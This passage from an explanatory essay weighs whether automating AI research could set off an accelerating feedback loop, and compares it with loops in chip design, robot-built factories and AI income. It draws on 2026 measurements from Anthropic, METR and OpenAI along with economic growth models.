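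None of these experiments measures how fast the useful number of researchers grows as software improves, the quantity that separates Trammell's cases. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that very large teams are possible, but not whether 1,000 agents would have taken much longer. Chan and colleagues estimated 20 million researchers for one company, far more than in any of these tests.

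### The ceiling on software

Even if training and coordination keep pace, r must eventually fall below one, because any given hardware limits what better software can do. For example, no program could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert. Forethought estimates that when AI first automates all AI research, training efficiency could still improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16.

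The estimate uses the human brain as an intermediate point. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28, and estimates that training would have to become 100 to a million times more efficient to match the brain. Software might then become another 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient, because a brain sees little data for its size, most of that data has nothing to do with AI research, and biology rules out learning methods that computers can use.

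Most of these figures are guesses. The largest historical gain Forethought cites is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years, for models at GPT-2's level. The ceiling could also be much lower in practice. Ord notes that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible software, and that missing training data or weaknesses in the first system could stop progress even earlier. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of ability.

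Progress stops accelerating when r falls to one, which happens well before software reaches the ceiling, where r is zero. In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. By then, the feedback loop has made progress at most about a third faster than it was just after automation. If r starts at 2.4, the acceleration lasts for 58 per cent of the doublings, and progress becomes at least five times as fast. So an r only slightly above one would add little to the initial speed-up from automation.

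The steady fall in r is also an assumption. Forethought accepts that returns could worsen much sooner, for instance if the remaining improvements need enormous experiments. Returns could also hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, which would allow a longer and faster explosion.

A company could also end the acceleration on purpose by giving its AI researchers other work, such as safety research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that diverting a constant share of these researchers only delays a singularity. If λ is one, diverting half of them doubles the time until the singularity arrives. If r is about 1.4, progress slows to steady exponential growth only if the diverted share rises as AI improves, reaching 47 per cent when capability is ten times today's level and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times.

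## Is AI already improving AI strongly enough to sustain an acceleration?

The forecasts above describe fully automated AI research, which no company has yet achieved. But AI already does part of the work, and in 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures about it. People use these figures to support three claims: that AI does much of the research, that AI has made progress faster, and that the speed-up sustains itself. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A company could have AI write all its code and progress no faster, because its experiments take as long as before. Or its progress could double in speed but then accelerate no further.

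### How much of the research AI does

The clearest figures are about code. In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was a few per cent. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

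OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the figure, found no public data on the size of the share. A 100-fold increase means it started at no more than 1 per cent, but it could have grown from about 1 per cent to nearly all research compute, or from 0.001 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

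AI is also good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

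A second Anthropic test was closer to a whole research project. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from zero, where the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, where it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

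Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred the best model's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The sample favours the AI because it contains only moments when the person could have done better, so the rise over five months is more informative than the 64 per cent.

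In September, Anthropic began to track how much of its research AI performs itself, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Todd's post in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Todd's trend, people still led most of the research in late 2026.

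### What the extra work is worth

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely, and Anthropic also expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

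People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about risk. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 study in which AI made software engineers less productive. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

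Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried instead to infer the gain from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, then under standard economic assumptions this increase means that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. For example, if coding is half of a researcher's job and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the job is one, eight times the code makes the researcher 2.8 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

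These estimates of the gain per person range from 1.4-fold to fourfold. The gain in a laboratory's progress should be smaller, because research also needs compute for experiments.

### Has progress become faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to answer this question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

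METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

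Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

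The faster pace could have causes other than AI, such as companies having more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, and more revenue buys more compute. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

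This finding counts against larger training runs as the cause, but higher spending could still be responsible. Staff and experimental compute also grew, and either could have produced better algorithms without help from AI. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

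Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of less than twofold, and that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

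### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks change and become less useful over time, so OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure, the pretraining loss. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and the loss, or log-perplexity, is the model's error on text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

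GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If the new rate continued, loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in five to six months.

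Steady growth in compute should make the decline in loss slow down, because under the usual scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, each equal drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. The break in the trend could come from better algorithms, an unusually large jump in compute, or training data that contains more code like OpenAI's. We can't tell from the losses which of these caused it, or whether AI or people found the improvements.

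Loss also misses part of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write working code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models that anyone can download and that have the same pretraining loss, ECI scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores for downloadable models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). A sevenfold acceleration in loss is therefore compatible with a much smaller acceleration in what models can do.

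### Is the speed-up self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tested this with a condition that multiplies three quantities around the feedback loop. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(returns to research) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

- **Returns to research (r): about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and experimental compute.
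- **ECI points gained from better algorithms: about 6.5.** This comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute. It means that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, provided that better algorithms help as much as extra compute.
- **Research effort gained per ECI point: unknown.** Almost no evidence exists, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be.

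When r is one, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

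Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no help at the start and, by the end, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had estimated. That is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. To reach 15 per cent, AI would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive over the same 16 points. At 9 per cent, the product of the three quantities is 0.56, and a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 48 per cent.

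The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold estimate is likely exaggerated and describes people's output, which is only part of research effort. If labour's share of research effort is one third, as Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's budget, four times as much labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 8 per cent if r were 1.89, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models based on counting papers. A more recent estimate, which includes every stage of training, is that efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. A gain of 9 per cent per point would exceed either threshold.

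An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the figure for those eight would be about 17 per cent, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such a rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's code output per engineer fits this pattern. It was flat until 2025, then rose, and rose faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer.

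METR's survey, by contrast, suggests that the gains from AI will slow. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold by March 2025 and twofold by March 2026, but they forecast only 2.5-fold by March 2027, a gain of 25 per cent in a year, after 54 per cent the year before. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI working alone may quickly use up the easy improvements to an algorithm and then stall. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

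### Would newer data change the answer?

The calibration dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record, but METR's findings allow a rough update. Suppose that better algorithms and more compute each used to contribute half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, and that compute still contributes as much as before. If capabilities are now improving twice as fast, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it alone made algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast.

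If twice the research effort brings twice the progress, effort also rose 2.6-fold. That is 6 per cent per point if the rise was spread over the same 16 points, or 12 per cent if it all came in the last eight, which is still slightly below the threshold. Duplicated work would raise both figures, because the same speed-up would then have taken more effort. With λ at 0.6, they become 10 and 20 per cent. The newer data therefore make a self-sustaining acceleration more plausible than the original calibration did, but whether the loop has crossed the threshold depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

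Public ECI scores offer another check. OpenAI's best score in Epoch AI's *Models* rose from 159 in March 2026 to 166 in September. At the threshold of 15 per cent per point, that rise would have had to nearly triple OpenAI's research effort within six months. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled compared with the period before October 2025, so a gain that large from half a year of better models seems unlikely. OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm it or rule it out.

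The formula for r can't be applied directly to the loss record, because it uses a ratio of growth rates that is valid only while efficiency grows steadily. The break in the trend suggests that efficiency may no longer be growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring r under those conditions as future work.

Every leading company is still adding staff and chips, so nobody can tell whether progress would keep speeding up without that growth. A single doubling of the pace is also consistent with a one-off gain from automation. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

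### What companies would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would narrow these uncertainties. The most important are in the table.

| Data needed | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model since 2024, including the later stages of training | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Yearly spending on staff, experiments and compute that runs AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing, and so r | Scattered estimates, and nothing on compute that runs AI researchers |
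| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Whether better algorithms help as much as extra compute | Studies of a few older designs |
| Controlled trials of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model | Research effort gained per ECI point | Staff surveys and lines of code |
| AI's results on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | How much AI contributes without people | Benchmarks and selected examples |

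The controlled trials matter most, because they would measure how much a newer model increases research output, and there is almost no evidence on that. A company could give the newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, then compare their results. Because a new model often scores only a few points higher than the last, the trial would have to detect differences of 10 or 20 per cent in research output, which is hard when projects vary so much.

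Companies may not want competitors to see how they divide their compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams. Those evaluators could estimate all three quantities and publish only the result of multiplying them together. Readers could then see how close the loop is to the threshold without learning how the company does its research.

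## Do other AI abilities have feedback loops as strong?

The evidence so far concerns one feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software. The case for restricting research ability in particular also depends on its fifth premise, that no other AI ability has a loop as strong. An ability has a comparable loop if using it increases the supply of AI labour, meaning the amount of work that AI systems can do. That supply is the number of chips multiplied by the computing power of each chip and the efficiency of the software. AI research makes the software more efficient, an AI that designs better chips raises the power of each chip, and an AI that builds chip factories or earns money that its owner spends on chips increases the number of chips.

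### Chip design

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the software loop with two hardware loops. The chip technology loop covers research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). The chip production loop covers the physical work of making more chips.

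They start from an r of about 5 for chip technology, the value that Bloom and colleagues' data give for Moore's law. That figure counts every input to research, including equipment, so they reduce it to 3, assuming that thinking makes up 60 per cent of the total. They then double it to 6, because extra computing power can train a more capable model as well as run more copies of it. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have gone. Experts who believe that today's chip technology is close to its physical limits would lower it further, but the three authors expect it to stay well above one.

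| Loop | Returns to research (r) | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1 | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | About 4, less as limits approach | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The percentages are judgements from a self-described rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The percentages are also correlated, because both hardware loops would weaken if extra compute did little to make AI more useful, and all three loops would weaken if extra intelligence did little for research.

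The ranking of chips above software is better supported than the percentages. The evidence for chips covers more than four decades of steady progress, and the ranking doesn't depend on the most doubtful step, the doubling from 3 to 6. Without that doubling, the same later reduction would leave r at about 2, still well above most estimates for AI software.

Chip design therefore probably has the stronger loop, but a much slower one. New designs take years to reach production, and then they improve only the chips made from then on. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). If a new design made every new chip twice as powerful, then at that growth rate the total stock of compute would be 1.5 times as large as otherwise after seven months, and 1.75 times after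 fourteen. If factories made only enough chips to replace old ones, the full doubling would take as long as a chip lasts. Software that runs twice as efficiently, by contrast, doubles the output of every existing chip as soon as a company installs it.

### Factories and robots

The argument for the chip production loop is simpler and hardly depends on research. If robots do all the work of building robots, factories and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many of each. That alone gives an r of one. Better robots raise r above one, while scarcer raw materials lower it. In the past, innovation has more than made up for scarce materials, which is why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give this loop the best odds of an r above one.

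Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such a loop could go using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy that produces all its own inputs can grow. If robots replaced workers and production methods stayed as they were in America in 2017, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

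Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Once factories can make their own workers, reinvesting much more becomes profitable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double every 20 months.

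Binder assumes that technology stands still, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Growth would be very fast but would not accelerate, though new technology could change that. It would start slowly because few of the necessary robots exist. Total output would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would take about four. Tasks that robots can't do would limit growth less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it until production had grown 20-fold.

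Even this loop might not make compute grow faster than it does now. If physical output doubled every year and chips continued to double in power every two years, compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it already grows about 3.3-fold a year. Compute could grow faster than 2.8-fold, because the chip industry can outgrow the rest of the economy while it is small, and AI could speed up chip research. But the comparison suggests that automated factories would mainly allow compute to keep growing at about its present rate, whereas automated software research could make software progress many times faster than it is today.

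Binder also assumes AI that can already do every job a person can do remotely, because such a system could operate a robot too. AI research is one of those jobs, so in this scenario the software loop is available before the robots are. Binder deliberately leaves the loop's effects out of the calculation.

### Work that pays for more compute

Almost any commercially useful ability can increase the supply of AI labour by earning income. A model that handles insurance claims doesn't improve AI directly, but its developer can spend the revenue on chips and data to build a better model. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop within a single company, where they consider it self-evidently at work already, and across a whole economy, where higher output pays for more investment in compute.

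In their model, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above one. One is the core loop, in which AI improves algorithms. In others, AI earns income that buys training compute and data, or compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. The rough calibration described earlier put the core loop at 0.56, so the income loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. Nobody knows whether they do, because calculating their strength requires five more elasticities, such as how much a better model raises income and how much extra training compute improves a model. This kind of acceleration would need a growing stock of chips, so it would not be self-sustaining in the sense used so far.

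Spending has increased the supply of AI labour about as fast as research has. Compute has doubled every seven months, and training efficiency every four and a half to nine months, depending on the estimate. Income from AI doesn't explain all the growth in compute, though, since investors also pay for chips expecting later profits.

This loop is harder to speed up than the software loop. One company can double its compute quickly by outbidding its rivals, but the whole industry can buy only what chip factories produce. Customers also have to find uses for the additional AI labour. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them.

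### Loops that strengthen one another

Treating each feedback loop separately understates their combined effect. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips speeds up research on that technology by 0.5 per cent and research on the other by 0.6 per cent. If only one technology improved, its growth rate would fall, because each 1 per cent improvement would speed up its research by only 0.5 per cent. If both improved by 1 per cent, research on each would speed up by 1.1 per cent, so growth would accelerate.

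Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole economy in the 2026 paper with the six-year simulation mentioned earlier. They model research in each sector with Jones's equation, giving each sector its own β. Two kinds of feedback connect the sectors. In the technological kind, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic kind, higher output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

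A simplified version of the condition shows how much each sector matters. Let f be the share of a sector's human tasks that AI takes over, with G for producing goods and services, T for research on technology in general, H for research on chips and S for research on AI software. If labour's share of income is α, growth is explosive when

f_G + (r_T/α) × f_T + r_H × f_H + r_S × f_S > 1

The weight on goods is one. If AI did all the production work, doubling the number of AI workers and machines would double output, which could pay for another doubling. General research has a low r of about 0.3, but better technology also leads to more investment in machines, so its weight is 0.3 divided by a labour share of 0.6, or 0.5. The weights on chips and software are their r values, 5 and 1.2, which brings the total to 7.7. If AI automated the same share of tasks in all four areas, growth would become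 explosive once that share passed 1/7.7, or 13 per cent.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that threshold. They also find that automating 8 per cent of tasks would be enough to double the economy's steady growth rate. With these weights, automating a task in chip research contributes five times as much to explosive growth as automating one in goods production, and about four times as much as automating one in AI software research.

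The same weights help to interpret the six-year simulation, which assumes full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere. Software contributes 1.2, which is enough on its own, and the other sectors add 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33. The result therefore doesn't show that the other loops could cause an explosion without software, but they do lower the returns to software research (r) needed for one. With 5 per cent automation elsewhere, r needs to exceed only about 0.68 instead of one, so an r of 0.7 would be just enough, although it would be too low for software alone. The paper acknowledges that growth this close to the threshold could still take many decades to become explosive.

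The 13 per cent figure is best treated as a lower bound. It is based on an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do, which means scarce human work never limits output. Automation over the past two centuries went far beyond 13 per cent without making growth explode. With stronger bottlenecks, the loops weaken as AI labour becomes plentiful. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that growth can still be explosive in that case, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

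### Research fields that feed back weakly

Some abilities could change the world while adding very little AI labour. A new cancer drug may save many lives, but it doesn't run any AI researchers, so it helps AI progress only through the money it earns. AI may still speed up drug research a great deal. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, examines how much AI can accelerate different fields. (He also wrote the 2018 paper on automation with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, whose equation this debate relies on.)

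In his model, the answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold everything else back. He draws on an earlier analysis of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median field had an elasticity of substitution between inputs of about 0.5. At that value, if AI became infinitely good at the tasks it does, the same research budget would produce progress faster by a factor of

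1 / (share of today's research spending that goes on the tasks AI doesn't do)²

About two thirds of research spending goes to people and a third to machines, buildings and materials. The table gives the largest possible speed-up in several cases.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Share of spending left | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
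| The same, plus a quarter of what people do | 1/2 | 4 |
| The same, plus nine tenths of what people do | 1/15 | 225 |

However clever AI is, it must take over about half of the work people do now to produce a tenfold speed-up. It could easily take over more than that in pure mathematics and software design, since they consist almost entirely of thinking. Jones expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics because they need long experiments and expensive equipment.

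Two past cases give this some support. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one step in drug design but has improved the whole process much less.

These are one-off gains, and later discoveries may become harder to make. A field has a strong feedback loop only if AI can speed up its research and the results increase the supply of AI labour. AI can speed up mathematics, but the results rarely increase that supply. Advances in chip technology do increase it, but part of the research is physical. AI software research meets both conditions, although the need for compute to run experiments limits it, as the need for particle accelerators limits physics.

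Jones adds that bottlenecks can slow research within a field, and that the fields that advance slowly can then hold back the whole economy. This weakens the economic loop in particular, because income can't grow explosively if only a few sectors do.

### Does broad automation matter more?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the focus on research is a mistake. They argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will raise growth mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

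Their first argument is that most growth doesn't come from research. American labour productivity has risen by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988. Privately funded research accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research for about the same, or a fifth in total. About half came from giving each worker more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is much more ordinary work to automate.

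The second argument is that an AI able to replace researchers could already replace most other workers. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others required laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or the use of specialised equipment. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect several disruptive waves of automation in ordinary jobs before AI takes over research.

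They also doubt that software research could accelerate much without more compute, for the reasons discussed earlier. But they accept that an AI that could fully automate research, and did nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

A forum post, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, replies that AI research may be among the first remote jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would save money even if the AI is expensive to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because research depends on the quality of the best ideas. Few regulations require a person to do the research. The post adds that Erdil and Barnett leave out the chip technology loop. It also predicts that competing countries will automate research on AI, chips and weapons before they automate consumer services, because that would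 add more to their power.

Events since then favour the reply on timing, at least for AI research. The list of medical tasks is weak evidence about work that needs no laboratory, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. Erdil and Barnett also cited the lack of dramatic acceleration from coding tools as evidence of bottlenecks. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, which is far short of an explosion but weakens that argument.

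Erdil and Barnett's figures on economic value remain a good reason to expect most of AI's income to come from ordinary work. But those figures measure how much research added to the economy when people did it, not how strongly research feeds back once its results enlarge the research workforce. Ordinary work could bring in most of the money while AI research has the faster loop. Erdil and Barnett suggest that broad automation could make growth perhaps ten times as fast as today, or more. Growth at ten times today's rate, roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, would double output about every three years. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one inside AI research, so they leave those larger loops out of their calibration.

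### Strength against speed

For the first few years, the length of each round can matter more than r. Suppose that AI does all software research and all chip research, that neither helps the other, and that λ is one in both. Suppose also that software has an r of 0.7, too low to accelerate, and takes 4.5 months to double the first time, while chips have an r of 4 and take two years. Software progress slows from the start, but software still doubles three times, an eightfold improvement, before chips double once. Chips overtake software only after about four and a half years, and would take longer if the calculation included the time needed to build factories.

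If r for software is 1.4, the contrast is much greater. The software loop would then reach its singularity after about 25 months, when chips would have only just doubled for the first time.

So AI research is unique in how fast its feedback loop can run, not in having a loop or in the loop's strength. Chip design probably has higher returns, robots that build robots come close to the threshold without any new ideas, and any ability that earns money can pay for more compute. But once AI can do the research, its loop can run faster than any other, because better software takes effect on chips that are already running.

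The software loop also depends on fewer people. A company can run it inside its own data centres, whereas the other loops need factories, suppliers, power stations or customers, which take time and are hard to hide. This advantage is smaller if experiments need ever more compute, because the same factories would then limit the software loop too. A rule based on loop strength alone would have to restrict AI that designs chips before AI that improves software.

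## If returns are below one, do research gains still differ from other gains?

If r is below one, even a fast feedback loop can fade quickly, because each improvement in software adds less to the research workforce than the next improvement requires. Sceptics can then argue that automated AI research is like any other useful invention. It makes one field more productive, researchers use up the ideas that the extra effort can reach, and growth slows again. On this view, a gain in research ability gives a one-off boost, just like a gain in an AI's ability to design drugs or batteries.

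A feedback loop doesn't refute this, because most useful tools help a little in making their own successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and those at Xerox could then develop the next photocopier slightly faster. This loop died out almost instantly. AI could follow the same pattern, although they think there is a roughly even chance that the software loop would accelerate instead.

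AI research isn't special in economic theory either. Benjamin Jones uses the same model for every research field. If r is below one, the sceptic is right that growth eventually slows in all of them, but the boost to growth may last much longer in fields with a feedback loop.

### The same boost in two fields

Suppose, for illustration, that AI multiplies research effort a hundredfold in both AI research and battery design. Better software adds AI researchers, while better batteries don't. In both fields λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so r is 0.83, and the technology doubled every 12 months before automation. Progress in both fields therefore starts out 100^0.5, or ten, times as fast as before.

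If A starts at one, the growth rate as a multiple of the old one is then

- **without the loop:** 10 × A^(−β)
- **with the loop:** 10 × A^(λ−β)

Battery design returns to its old pace when A^0.6 reaches ten, after about 5.5 doublings. In AI research, each doubling of software also doubles the number of researchers, which offsets most of the added difficulty, so progress returns to its old pace only when A^0.1 reaches ten, after about 33 doublings. The first ten doublings take about 15 years in battery design and about 17 months in AI research.

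If AI multiplies research effort by M, the number of doublings before the old pace returns is

- **without the loop:** r × log₂ M
- **with the loop:** [r / (1 − r)] × log₂ M

The loop therefore makes the boost last 1/(1 − r) times as many doublings. Tadepalli derives a result that helps to explain this factor. When total research to date, after allowing for duplication, rises by 1 per cent, the loop's growth rate falls by only 1 − r per cent. With fixed research effort and no loop, the growth rate would fall by the full 1 per cent.

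The table keeps λ at 0.5 and raises β to lower r. At the old pace, each technology would have doubled in the first year.

| Returns (r) | Boost without the loop | Boost with the loop | First-year improvement without the loop | First-year improvement with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 5.5 doublings, 2.2 years | 33 doublings, 13 years | 15-fold | 190-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3 doublings, 1.3 years | 6.6 doublings, 2.6 years | 8-fold | 20-fold |
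| 0.3 | 2.0 doublings, 9 months | 2.8 doublings, 13 months | 4.6-fold | 6.6-fold |

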